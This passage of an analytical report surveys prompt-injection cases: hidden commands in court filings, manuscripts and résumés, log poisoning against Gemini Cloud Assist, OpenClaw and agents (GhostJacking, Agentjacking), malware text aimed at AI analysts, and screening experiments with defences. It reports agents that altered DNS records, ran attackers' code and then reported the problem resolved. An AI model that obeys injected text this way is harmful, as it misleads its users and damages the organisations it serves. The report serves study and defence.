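The authorities began preparing before most of these cases became public. Sagin mentions a 2025 technical note in which Rondônia's state court described the tactic and called for detailed logs, human review and expert examination of suspicious files. In June 2026 the National Justice Council issued a note on hidden commands to the courts whose administration it oversees. The note covers prevention, detection, audits and response (CNJ, 2026). By August the Superior Court of Justice was using its AI hardware to look for injections, according to minutes (STJ, 2026).

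Brazil probably has so many known cases partly because its courts use AI so openly. Lawyers there have good reason to think that an AI system will read their petitions, and that system may also expose the hidden instructions.

### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. On 24 July 2026 Elliott filed a motion with instructions in tiny white type under the heading and again at the end. They directed any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it and to work towards reversing a clerk's refusal to enter a default against the defendant, but nobody at the court was using AI to read the filings.

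The court noticed the hidden text because two filings seemed to have more blank space than the plaintiff's others, according to an order quoted in 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) adds that Judge Walter Spader was reading the docket on paper at the time. Spader ordered Elliott to explain. Elliott's next filings contained more hidden text, this time jokes and a link to a video.

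Elliott defended the instruction as an audit to find out whether software was deciding the motions. Elliott told 404 Media that either the court used no AI and nobody would ever see the text, or an AI system would come across it and so confirm that one was in use. But the instruction was to agree, not to reveal that a machine had read it. A tool that followed it would have produced a summary in Elliott's favour, and a reader of that summary could not have known why. Spader did not believe the explanation. The judge noted that Elliott could have addressed the court's possible use of AI in visible text, and treated the choice to hide it as evidence of bad intent.

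In the ruling of 6 August (quoted extensively in Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*), Spader wrote that the hidden text had no effect on any decision, and that "the wrong lies in the attempt". Spader compared it to an ex parte communication, a private message to the judge that the other side cannot see or answer. Connecticut's new court rule on AI requires people to check an AI tool's output for problems such as invented citations, but does not cover what they feed into someone else's tool. Spader therefore relied on the good-faith certification that every filer makes and on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings.

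The penalty was mild: Elliott may continue the case but must file everything on paper at the clerk's office. The law firm Alston & Bird believes this is the first time an American court has sanctioned a litigant for trying to manipulate a court's AI. Spader cited the Parauapebas judgment in support, after translating it with Google's Gemini. The ruling describes honest use of AI by people who cannot afford a lawyer as welcome.

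404 Media also gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the motion and, when asked about a prompt injection, replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it. This is weak evidence about how such tools behave, because it was one attempt with one model on a motion that the clerk had already found deficient. The reply also followed a leading question, and a model's account of what influenced its answer may not be accurate.

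A year before this plaintiff's case, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*, the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel warned that hidden text could bias a summary of a brief without the judge seeing that text. Opposing lawyers face the same risk. Spader named an opponent's documents, witness statements and expert reports as possible carriers, and Bush and Gray think lawyers who fail to check such files could breach their duty of competence.

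### Manuscripts and peer review

Academic authors had tried the same thing a year before these rulings. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported hidden prompts in 17 manuscripts, mostly in computer science, on a public preprint server. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. The prompts were one to three sentences long, in white or very small type, and asked AI tools to give a "positive review only" or not to mention weaknesses. The report did not establish whether any reviewer had given the papers to a model, or whether any paper got a better review as a result.

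A co-author at KAIST in South Korea called the prompt inappropriate and said the team would withdraw its paper. A co-author at Waseda University in Tokyo defended the prompt as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who used AI even though many conferences forbid it.

The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected that defence. They said that hiding a request for a favourable review in a paper was scientific misconduct, even though reviewers were not supposed to use language models, and compared it to offering a bribe to someone who is not supposed to take one. They made an exception for hidden prompts meant only to detect whether a reviewer is using AI. Another large conference, ICLR, decided that an author who obtains a positive review this way is colluding with the reviewer, and that both are responsible.

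ICML then used the method itself for its 2026 conference, hiding instructions in the submitted papers to make any model that read them include particular phrases in its review. The organisers searched the reviews for those phrases and rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to.

This is the only one of these cases in which hidden text demonstrably changed what a model wrote in real use. The organisers could see the effect because they had asked for an odd phrase, chosen in advance, that a human reviewer would hardly write by chance. A favourable review or an invitation to interview would have been weaker evidence, since either has many possible causes. A genuine audit of the kind Elliott described would have looked like this. The result does not carry over directly to hiring, since getting a model to include a phrase may be much easier than getting it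 to reverse a judgement.

### Who is to blame

Judges in both countries had no doubt that hiding a command is deception. TRT-5 took the concealment itself as proof of a deliberate attempt to mislead the court. Employers are more divided. Taylor, the British recruiter, told the New York Times that some managers see "a stroke of genius" by an unconventional thinker and others see deceit.

Some people in recruitment put more of the blame on the software. Vyas writes that employers have built systems that reward people for knowing how to talk to machines rather than for being able to do the job. Sarah Franklin, chief executive of the HR software company Lattice, told Business Insider that applicants experiment because hiring looks like a black box to them. Razak argued that if agencies may use AI to screen CVs, it is only fair that applicants may use it too.

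Vyas and Franklin are probably right about why people hide instructions in résumés. An applicant who has sent out dozens of applications and heard nothing has little to lose. Razak's argument is weaker. An employer's use of AI might justify an applicant's use of AI to write a résumé, but a hidden command is meant to stop the software from comparing candidates at all. If it works, it mainly harms another applicant, who did not create the screening system. Spader's point about plain words also applies, since an applicant who objects to automated screening can say so where a recruiter will read it.

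It is easier to sympathize with applicants who hide a list of skills they really have because they fear the software will miss them. They are still concealing text, but they are not seeking a false result. In hiring, it is often unclear who added the hidden text, a problem the Brazilian courts largely avoided because a lawyer signs each petition.

Mintz advises employers to ask vendors how their products handle hidden text, including text inside images, and to test screening tools regularly and keep the records in case someone later challenges a hiring decision. Bush and Gray warn that a flag for hidden text should only prompt a closer look, since scanned documents and files made for screen readers can have legitimate hidden layers. The Ohio Employer Law Blog warns that existing employees could also hide a command in a workplace complaint, asking the AI that summarises it to call the allegations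 credible. If an employer finds such a command, the blog advises stopping the affected process, preserving the file and the logs, and working out what the AI changed or recommended.

### The cases nobody finds

Apart from ICML's deliberate test and the applicants who told their own stories, these cases became public because someone found the hidden text. White text leaves a gap on the page and is easy to reveal. People who hid text more carefully, or sent it to someone who never looked, are mostly missing from the record. Courts usually publish such cases but employers rarely do, so most applicants whom recruiters quietly rejected are missing too.

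These cases show that people try this in earnest and that some get caught. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many attempts were made and how many changed a result. Hidden text is not known to have altered the decision in any court case described here. That is mildly reassuring, but a successful injection would look like an ordinary win to everyone except the person who wrote it. The record also contains little about log files, where the public evidence comes mainly from researchers who found and reported flaws in products.

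A rise in reported cases would be hard to interpret. Brazil's courts started looking for hidden commands in earnest in 2026, so they will probably find more of them even if the number of lawyers writing them doesn't rise.

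## Disclosed flaws in products that read logs

Most of the public evidence about injected text in log files comes from security researchers. They set up a product, add text to its logs as an outsider could, and watch how the model responds. If the attack works, they usually tell the vendor before publishing an account of it. One success shows that the product can fail in that configuration, but gives little idea of how often an attack would work, or whether it would work at a company that had restricted what the model can do.

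### False log summaries

Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's AI assistant for companies that run software on Google Cloud, reads their logs to answer questions. On 19 December 2024, the security company Tenable told Google that outsiders could influence those answers. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes how researchers sent a web request to a mock victim's service, with the injected text in the label a browser uses to identify itself. Google Cloud logged the request as usual. The researchers then played the victim and asked Gemini about the log. The summary included the attacker's message and a link to a phishing page, a fake page built to collect passwords.

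The attacker needed a service that was open to the internet but did not need an account. A general question from the victim, such as why an app was failing for some users, could lead Gemini to read the poisoned entry without the victim selecting it. Gemini's interface shortened the log material it displayed, so the victim had to expand it to see the injected text.

Tenable describes a more harmful attack, in which Gemini looks up the victim's cloud resources or badly configured permissions and puts what it finds into a link. Clicking the link would send the information to the attacker. Tenable says only that this "should be possible", because Gemini has permission to look those things up. Tenable's advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, rates the flaw medium. That seems about right, since the researchers demonstrated only a misleading answer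 that a person still had to act on.

A wrong network address in a log summary is much harder for an analyst to notice than an unexpected link. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes a 2025 test in which a consultant at SpiderLabs, the company's research team, asked language models to summarize log entries from a web server, a remote-login service and Windows. Each entry contained an instruction to change the request's source address. Every summary gave the false address without mentioning the change.

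In the Windows example, the summary also named a payroll computer as the source of a failed login, then recommended checking the false address for malicious activity. An analyst who followed that advice would have investigated the wrong machine first while the attack continued.

The tests were minimal. LevelBlue does not name the three models, the operator's instructions were a couple of sentences long, and the article shows one or two outputs for each kind of log. The consultant tested no named commercial product. The results show that some models available in 2025 would follow an instruction in a log entry to falsify an address, in a set-up much like one a company might build for itself. A more careful product could copy the address from the log's address field and use the model only for the commentary, so that the model could misinterpret an event but not falsify its source.

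### What the vendors changed

Google confirmed Tenable's finding on 2 January 2025, paid a bounty in February, and reported on 5 March that it had fixed the issue. According to Tenable, Google fixed it by no longer displaying working hyperlinks in log summaries. The reader now sees the link's address as text instead of a clickable phrase.

This change makes phishing harder, because a clickable phrase can hide where it leads. It also makes stealing data through a link harder, since the victim would have to copy the address into a browser. But it affects only how the interface displays the answer. The model still reads the log entry alongside the user's question, so a sentence in the entry can still alter the summary. The fix would not help if an injection led Gemini to describe a break-in as routine maintenance, because that attack needs no link.

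Google may have other protections that it has not described in detail. Tenable found that Gemini sometimes refused to respond when it detected an injection, and Google says it uses several layers of defence. Google went further in response to a related flaw that Tenable reported, rolling back the vulnerable model. That flaw let a malicious website plant text in a user's search history. But for log summaries, the only change Tenable describes is to the links.

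The developers of OpenClaw fixed a similar problem where the log is written, rather than where it is read. OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that can read a user's messages, run commands and connect to cloud services. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) describes how researchers installed it, had trouble with the settings and asked it to diagnose the problem. When OpenClaw read its own logs, the researchers noticed that they contained text from outside connections. Anyone who could reach the program over a network could add text to the logs without logging in, and more than 10,000 copies appeared to be reachable from the internet.

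*OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (GitHub, 2026), the project's advisory of 17 February 2026, rates the severity as low. From version 2026.2.13, OpenClaw removes control and formatting characters from the header text and limits its length before logging it. This gives an attacker less room and makes it harder to make the text look like a separate log record, but some of the attacker's words still reach the log. The advisory therefore advises users to treat logs as untrusted when an AI system helps with debugging, and not to let it automatically carry out instructions it finds there.

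The low rating fits the evidence, because Eye Security found a way to plant text in the logs but no reliable attack. In its test, the OpenClaw agent noticed the text, warned of a possible injection and took no harmful action. The researchers expected that someone with more time might write more convincing text. Their caution was reasonable. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that in a test the security start-up Tenet ran later in 2026, one AI system repeatedly refused an attack before carrying it out. A few refusals are therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe.

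While preparing the Windows example, the SpiderLabs consultant found that Windows logged attempted usernames and domain names much longer than the documentation had suggested, which left plenty of room for injected text. LevelBlue withheld the example while it contacted Microsoft, whose security team replied that the issue did not meet its published threshold for immediate servicing. LevelBlue then named Microsoft in a 2026 follow-up, *Scenario 3*.

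The consultant had asked Microsoft about the length of a log field, not about a flaw in one of its AI products, and Microsoft's reply to that narrow question is defensible. Windows had accurately recorded what somebody typed, and shorter fields would help only a little, since attackers can put text in many other kinds of log. But if Microsoft doesn't change the field, whoever connects a language model to Windows logs has to deal with the risk, and that person may not know that strangers can write whole sentences in a username.

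### Blocked requests that reach an agent

On 9 August 2026, Tenet showed at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, that text in a log can also lead an agent to take harmful actions. Tenet called the technique "GhostJacking". The demonstrations involved three services that companies connect to AI agents: Cloudflare, which filters and routes web traffic; Datadog, which monitors computer systems; and Sentry, which collects error reports from software.

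In the Cloudflare demonstration, an attacker sent a request that the firewall correctly blocked but logged word for word, including text written to look like a security finding. When an analyst asked an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent treated the text as a real problem and changed the company's DNS records to fix it. Other computers use these records to determine where to send the company's web traffic and email, so the change let the attacker divert both. The agent then reported the problem as resolved.

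The firewall blocked the request before it reached the website, but the log still exposed the attacker's text to an agent that could change the company's domain settings. The website itself might not have had permission to change them.

Those permissions were essential to the attack. In Tenet's demonstration, the coding agent Cursor could both read Cloudflare data and change Cloudflare settings, according to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*. An agent that could only read the log might have given the analyst a false report, but it could not have redirected the domain. Tenet reports that the attack worked in nine out of ten tries against Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Sonnet 4.6 model. That rate applies only to one agent and one model in a set-up that Tenet chose.

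The Datadog attack started with a key that websites use to send monitoring data. Companies often expose these keys in their web pages, and Tenet found more than 2,700 of them. In the demonstration, an attacker used one to submit a false alert. When an engineer asked Claude Code to look for errors, it ran the attacker's code, which stole cloud credentials.

In the Sentry attack, Sentry's agent, Seer, read a fake error report and adopted the attacker's proposed fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent then accepted Seer's conclusion and ran the attacker's code. The coding agent had no easy way to tell that the fix came from the attacker.

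Some coverage overstated how many companies were exposed. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) opens by stating that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That figure seems to come from how many of them use the products, which the article puts at 42% for Cloudflare and 48% for Datadog. A company that uses Cloudflare is exposed to this attack only if it also gives an agent access to the logs and permission to change settings. Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up and confirmed that six of them were in the Fortune 500, just over 1% of the list. The true number could be higher, because an outsider cannot see every company's set-up, but the published findings do not support a figure of half.

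### Who should fix it

Tenet reported the GhostJacking findings to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry in June 2026. In the statement quoted by SC Media, Tenet said that everything fixable had been fixed before the talk and that the wider pattern was "a design reality the platforms acknowledge cannot be closed at their end". This is Tenet's account of the vendors' position, and Tenet sells software that monitors agents as they run, so it benefits if customers believe the platforms cannot solve the problem.

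Sentry's response to an earlier Tenet finding supports part of that account. In June 2026, Tenet showed that a fake Sentry error report could get coding agents to run an attacker's code, and called this "Agentjacking". Tenet told Sentry on 3 June. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix the cause, which it called "technically not defensible". Sentry did add a filter that blocks one specific string. Forkast (2026), which also relies on Tenet's version of events, reports that Sentry acknowledged the findings the day it received them.

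Sentry has a point, because its service has to accept error reports from software running on strangers' computers, and a real error message can contain almost anything. Requiring a secret key would not help much, because a website has to send its key to every visitor's browser. A filter for one string would block copies of Tenet's text, but an attacker could get past it with different wording.

Even so, Sentry could probably do more. Tenet's fake report succeeded partly because its formatting matched Sentry's own repair advice. If Sentry clearly labelled the parts of each report that came from outside, attackers would find it harder to pass text off as official guidance. Labels alone would not be enough, since Forkast reports that agents ran Tenet's code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data.

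Companies can limit the damage by restricting what their agents can do, but this does not stop false reports. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima, who works on incident response at the Japanese company NTT DATA, tested an agent that investigates computers after a break-in. Nakajima planted text in records the agent would collect from a compromised machine. The text could make the agent hide signs of the attack, blame a harmless program, or run commands on other machines. Giving the agent only an investigator's permissions prevented it from running the commands. It could still hide the attack or blame the wrong program, because both require only a false answer.

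Vendors can fully repair some of the flaws that researchers find alongside these. Tenet also found that a malicious document could get data out of Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, despite its network restrictions, because the application accepted a security token that belonged to someone else's environment. Anthropic patched this flaw before the talk. Programmers can write a definite rule for which tokens to accept, but not for telling genuine error messages from fake ones.

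### Attempts by real attackers

Some attackers have already written text aimed at the AI systems that security teams use, though the public examples mostly involve files and bug reports, not logs. In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded malware to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes text inside the program that told any AI model analysing it to ignore its instructions and report that it found no malware. Check Point gave the program to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with the analysis.

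The malware, which its author apparently named Skynet, was unfinished. It collected private files but printed their contents instead of sending them anywhere. Hendrik de Bruin, a consultant at Check Point, told The Stack that it was "definitely not at a nation-state level of sophistication". Check Point guessed that the author might have included the message out of practical interest, out of curiosity or as a personal statement.

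A more capable group tried something similar a year later. SentinelOne's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a program for spying on Mac users that the company attributes with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. The program contained fake system-failure messages meant to make an AI agent treat its session as unreliable and stop or refuse to continue. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* reports that there were 38 messages, which warned of problems such as memory errors and expired access.

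Gaslight's messages are closer to data injection than to a command. Skynet's author told the model what verdict to give, while Gaslight's messages gave it false evidence that it could not do its work. Training a model to ignore commands in a file might not help much against that, since an agent needs to notice when its tools have failed. The attackers also had less to achieve, because an analyst might question a report that a suspicious file was clean but could easily blame an abandoned analysis on a technical fault. The sample shows that a serious group thought the method worth trying, but not that it worked on anyone's system.

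In February 2026, an attacker tried to inject instructions into a Datadog workflow that used Claude to sort bug reports for the company's open-source software. Anyone could submit a report. According to sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026), the attacker, apparently an AI agent, submitted two reports with instructions for Claude to relabel every report, change the file that lists who is responsible for the code, and post a message to the company's chat system. Claude identified the text as malicious and did its normal sorting.

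This attempt is the closest of the three to the log attacks, because the system automatically read text from a stranger and had tools it could misuse. It is also a counterexample to Tenet's demonstrations, several of which also used Claude. But Datadog's attacker asked for several conspicuous actions unrelated to sorting a bug report, whereas Tenet's text proposed a repair to an agent that a user had just asked to find and fix problems, so following it looked like part of the job.

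### Confirmed harm

As of August 2026, no public report had confirmed that an attacker harmed an organisation through text that an AI system read in a log. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) describes all the reported GhostJacking attacks as controlled laboratory tests.

Tenet Security's Agentjacking research came closer to a real attack. *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports that more than 100 agents acted on Tenet's injected errors "in controlled testing", and that agents ran its code at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* refers to over 100 "real-world targets". If those descriptions are accurate, the attack worked on agents that other people had set up for their own work, which is stronger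 evidence than a demonstration on Tenet's own machines. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* describes the companies as compromised, but researchers carried out the attack, and Tenet does not report stealing anything for its own use.

Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations whose Sentry keys would let an outsider submit a fake report. An attacker could try all of them, but the attack would not necessarily succeed, because some may have no coding agent connected to Sentry or may require a person to approve each command before the agent runs it.

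The lack of confirmed cases is only modestly reassuring. An agent that changes a setting uses access the company has already given it, so security software may not flag the change. Companies also have little reason to publicise such an incident. On the other hand, many attackers may not have needed a new method, because they can still get what they want with a stolen password or an unpatched server.

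Injected text usually remains in the log after an attack, so companies could search their stored logs for text addressed to AI systems, much as hireEZ searched its résumés. Even a rough count would give a better idea of how often attackers try this than another laboratory demonstration would.

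## Experiments on AI résumé screening

An experimenter can test whether a hidden sentence helps an applicant by giving a model the same résumé with and without the sentence. Baxi and colleagues did this with small pools of invented applicants and published the results in *Findings of ACL 2026*, the proceedings of a large conference on language processing.

### Ten applicants and one added sentence

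Each pool held ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job that asked for at least five years' experience. In the equal pool, all ten candidates had five years. In the mixed pool, five had ten years and the other five had five. OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini and the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 each read the job advertisement and the ten résumés in random order, then ranked the candidates from first to tenth without ties.

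The team then added one of two sentences to a single résumé. The descriptive sentence called the candidate "exceptionally well-qualified". The instructive sentence told the model to rate the candidate above all the others, whatever the résumé contained. Neither mentioned a new qualification. The team ran each set-up for 100 rounds.

Baxi and colleagues report rank gain and success rate. Rank gain is the candidate's place without the sentence minus their place with it, so a move from sixth to second is a gain of 4. The success rate is the share of rounds with a gain above zero, so a rise of one place counts as much as a rise of nine.

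Both measures have a maximum, which the paper does not give. Ten equal candidates have an average place of 5.5, so moving each to first would produce an average gain of 4.5 places. One of the ten is already first and cannot rise, which limits the success rate to 90%. If the model sorts a mixed pool by experience, the stronger candidates start in places 1 to 5, so they can gain at most 2 places on average, with a success rate of at most 80%. The weaker candidates start in places 6 to 10, so they can gain up to 7 places on average, with a success rate of up to 100%.

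| Who added the sentence | Model | Gain, descriptive | Gain, instructive | Largest possible gain | Success, descriptive | Success, instructive | Highest possible success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.158 | 4.086 | 4.5 | 86.2% | 85.4% | 90% |
| One of ten equals | GPT-4o-mini | 0.638 | 2.364 | 4.5 | 7.4% | 59.7% | 90% |
| A stronger candidate | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.456 | 1.964 | 2 | 59.2% | 79.0% | 80% |
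| A stronger candidate | GPT-4o-mini | 0.112 | 1.028 | 2 | 13.6% | 49.0% | 80% |
| A weaker candidate | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.038 | 6.496 | 7 | 41.0% | 93.2% | 100% |
| A weaker candidate | GPT-4o-mini | −0.044 | 2.636 | 7 | 6.8% | 45.6% | 100% |

Among equally qualified candidates, adding either the praise or the command to a résumé moved the candidate almost as far up DeepSeek-V3.2's ranking as possible. With GPT-4o-mini, the praise had little effect, and the command had about half the maximum possible effect.

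GPT-4o-mini's average gain of 0.638 in the equal pool looks inconsistent with its success rate of 7.4%. Even if every success had moved a résumé from last place to first, the average gain would have been only 0.67.

### Whether experience limits the effect

Baxi and colleagues conclude that injection is less effective on average when candidates differ in quality. This can be checked because the largest possible gain, averaged over all ten candidates, is 4.5 in both kinds of pool.

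The conclusion holds for the descriptive sentence. DeepSeek-V3.2's average gain from it fell from 4.158 in the equal pool to about 2.25 in the mixed pool. GPT-4o-mini's response to the command also weakened, from 2.364 to about 1.83, but DeepSeek-V3.2's increased slightly, from 4.086 to 4.23. A weaker candidate who added the command had an average rank of about 1.5, ahead of nearly all the candidates with twice the experience.

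The command moved stronger candidates up about 2 places, compared with 6.5 for weaker ones. Stronger candidates' average place with the command was 1.04, which left almost no room to rise further, so their smaller gain doesn't show that experience restrained the model.

The paper's appendices do not settle the matter. They report a test of the difference between stronger and weaker candidates only for the descriptive sentence, with which the stronger ones succeeded more often (59.2% against 41.0%). Baxi and colleagues attribute this to the stronger candidates' better starting positions, but candidates who start higher have less room to rise. With the command, the weaker candidates succeeded more often. The appendices also mislabel two differences between group averages as *t*-statistics, though the confidence intervals beside them do support a real difference.

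A more likely explanation is that a model can weigh praise against years of experience, whereas the command was to disregard the résumé altogether. DeepSeek-V3.2 apparently weighed the praise. In most rounds the descriptive sentence had no effect, but when it worked for a weaker candidate, it moved that candidate more than seven places on average.

Years of experience are a narrow measure of quality, and every candidate here could have done the job. The results concern the ranking of qualified people, which often determines who is shortlisted. When one of ten equal candidates rises 4.5 places, the other nine fall by only half a place each on average, but anyone pushed below the cut-off loses the interview.

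### When most applicants add the sentence

Baxi and colleagues also added the sentence to several résumés at once, trying every combination of candidates in each of 30 rounds. DeepSeek-V3.2's average gain and success rate fell steadily as more résumés included the sentence, and the success rate approached zero once eight or more of the ten did. GPT-4o-mini showed the same decline with the command.

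Part of this is arithmetic, because ten applicants share ten places and one can rise only if another falls. If *k* of ten equal candidates add the sentence, they can at best take the top *k* places. This improves their average place from 5.5 to (*k* + 1)/2, a gain of (10 − *k*)/2. The maximum average gain is therefore 4.5 places if one candidate adds the sentence, 2.5 if five do, 1 if eight do and zero if all ten do.

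The near-zero success rate suggests that DeepSeek-V3.2 had largely stopped responding to the injected sentence, perhaps because text that appears in nearly every résumé no longer distinguishes anyone. Lack of room to rise does not explain the rate. If the model had still ranked all eight injectors above the other two candidates and otherwise kept its original order, two-thirds of the injectors would have gained at least one place on average. The remaining third would not have risen because they were already ahead of both.

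In the mixed pool, the weaker candidates' gains also shrank as more of them added the command, even though all five could have risen five places by overtaking the stronger group.

Employers can't rely on this effect for protection. Hidden commands are so rare in real résumés that an applicant who uses one will usually be the only one in the pool doing so, and the command worked best in that situation.

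### Commands, false experience and keywords

In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of text and models. They collected 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job postings, and used software to match people to jobs they might plausibly apply for. A model then judged candidates one at a time as a strong match, a potential match or no match. The paper reports a sample of 150 job–candidate pairs, though its other figures suggest 463 pairs across 150 jobs.

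The team tried four kinds of inserted text, each in four places in the profile:

- a direct command to treat the candidate as a strong match
- invented work experience that fitted the job
- a repeated list of keywords from the job posting
- a false notice that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements.

An attack succeeded if the candidate's label rose. The table gives the success rates for six of the twelve model settings.

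| Model and setting | Command | False experience | Keywords | False job requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 28.9% | 13.5% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 19.2% | 8.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.6% | 40.0% | 6.6% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 32.5% | 46.2% | 22.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 16.6% | 9.1% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 97.1% | 93.7% | 95.9% |

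The false job requirements worked best in most settings. A candidate who cannot meet the requirements gains more from lowering them than from added praise. But the inserted notices also contained some direct commands, so this category mixes false information with instructions.

GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini were by far the easiest to influence when set to minimal reasoning, in which a model answers almost immediately instead of working through the problem first. Mu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's approach to safety training may be responsible. Training can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 Mini was among the more resistant models when set to high reasoning. An employer who chooses the faster setting to save money may lose much of that resistance.

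Some of the lower rates could be partly noise. A model's decision about a candidate may change when nothing relevant has changed, and Mu and colleagues did not add harmless text to any profiles for comparison. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) rewrote candidate profiles in different wording and layouts and discarded any version that altered the evidence of competence. They tested only open models, in six configurations, and screening decisions still changed with presentation alone. A 7% success rate for keywords is therefore weak evidence that the keywords had any effect, but 97.5% is far too high to be noise.

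The models' ratings of unaltered profiles also differed. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B rated 80.3% of candidates as strong or potential matches, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 19.9% of the same candidates that way. For many applicants, the employer's choice of model would matter more than any instructions hidden in a résumé.

Three annotators with hiring experience also often disagreed, and all chose the same label for only 20 of the 61 pairs they judged. In 19 of those 20, they agreed that the candidate was not a match. Averaged over the models and attacks, inserted text raised the acceptance rate in these 19 pairs from 5.3% to 42.2%. This is the study's most direct evidence that an injection can promote someone whom recruiters would reject, though the sample is small.

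### What a defence costs honest applicants

Mu and colleagues tested two defences. One added a rule to the prompt telling the model to reject any candidate who was trying to cheat. The other retrained the model to point out unrelated instructions that the team had planted in general conversations. The model was probably Qwen3 8B with reasoning off, because its acceptance rate matches the one measured before any defence.

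| Defence | Command | False experience | Keywords | False job requirements | Unaltered profiles accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 41.1% | 16.3% | 80.9% | 46.2% |
| Rule in the prompt | 18.8% | 21.0% | 7.9% | 80.7% | 33.7% |
| Retraining | 16.0% | 24.5% | 12.3% | 54.6% | 35.9% |
| Both | 9.1% | 7.0% | 6.6% | 41.1% | 26.8% |

The two defenses together cut the average attack success rate from 42% to 16%, but they also cut the share of honest candidates whom the model accepted from 46.2% to 26.8%. Mu and colleagues describe this as a rise of 19.4 percentage points in false rejections, which understates the effect, because the model now rejected about two in five of the honest applicants who would have passed. With the prompt rule alone, the model rejected more than a quarter of them, and the rule had almost no effect on the false job requirements.

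A model that rejects more applicants overall will also accept fewer who cheat, so some of the apparent protection may just be strictness. An employer would probably not want to lose two-fifths of its acceptable candidates to stop a trick that perhaps one applicant in several thousand tries.

### Warnings that tell the model to ignore the text

In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy (2025) at Indeed aimed to stop hidden text in résumés from influencing the AI, but without punishing applicants who might not have added it themselves.

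Their system checks a résumé against each of an employer's criteria and gives a label from 0 to 4, where 0 means no evidence for that criterion. Each experiment used the same 50 pairs of jobs and real job seekers, with 485 criteria in all. The researchers inserted one of ten texts into every résumé, three times over, and counted the attack as successful if it significantly reduced the number of zeros. They ran 1,200 experiments, covering five OpenAI models and 24 ways of building the prompt.

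Attacks succeeded in 52.1% of the experiments with GPT-4.1 mini, 48.7% with GPT-4.1 nano, 20.8% with o3-mini, 9.6% with GPT-4.1 and 0.8% with o4-mini. These are shares of experiments, averaged over good and bad prompts, so they are not comparable with Mu and colleagues' shares of candidates. Among the texts tested, appeals to pity rarely worked, while a claim that the chief executive had already approved the candidate succeeded in nearly half of the experiments.

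The best prompt put the résumé in a separate message, marked it as untrusted, and warned immediately before and after it that the candidate was trying to manipulate the model. With this prompt, no attack succeeded against four of the five models, but two of the ten attack texts still worked on GPT-4.1 nano.

The finding that no attack succeeded does not rule out smaller effects. Akdemir and Levy set a strict threshold because they made so many comparisons. If they corrected for all 1,200, the share of zeros would have had to fall from about 34% to below 23% for an attack to count as a success. A text that changed the model's score on one criterion in twenty would have counted as a failure.

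They found no downside to giving most of the models this warning for every résumé, though o4-mini sometimes refused to answer. But they had not yet measured how the warnings affected the overall quality of the labels. The prompt rule in the other study affected honest candidates, so an employer should measure this before copying the method.

Real models also respond to such markings less consistently than a simple design might suggest. Barach (2026) reports in *ResumeShield* that placing markers around the résumé and declaring the text inside to be data cut attack success from 100% to 0% on 72 synthetic résumés. The screener was a short program with fixed rules that obeyed commands outside the markers and ignored those inside, so the result follows from how Barach wrote the program. Barach acknowledges this and names tests on live models as the most important next step.

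Akdemir and Levy's results give some idea of what such tests would find. Marking the résumé as untrusted, without explaining why, lowered the success rate only from 54% to 48% in one response format and from 34% to 30% in the other. Adding an explanation lowered the rates to 30% and 14%, respectively.

### Two smaller tests

In Wirth's case study, hidden text got the weakest of three invented candidates recommended for a data scientist job. The strongest candidate had a doctorate in computational linguistics, while the weakest had a business degree and had worked as a supermarket cashier. The study also compared two versions of Qwen3 30B, a standard one and a reasoning one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

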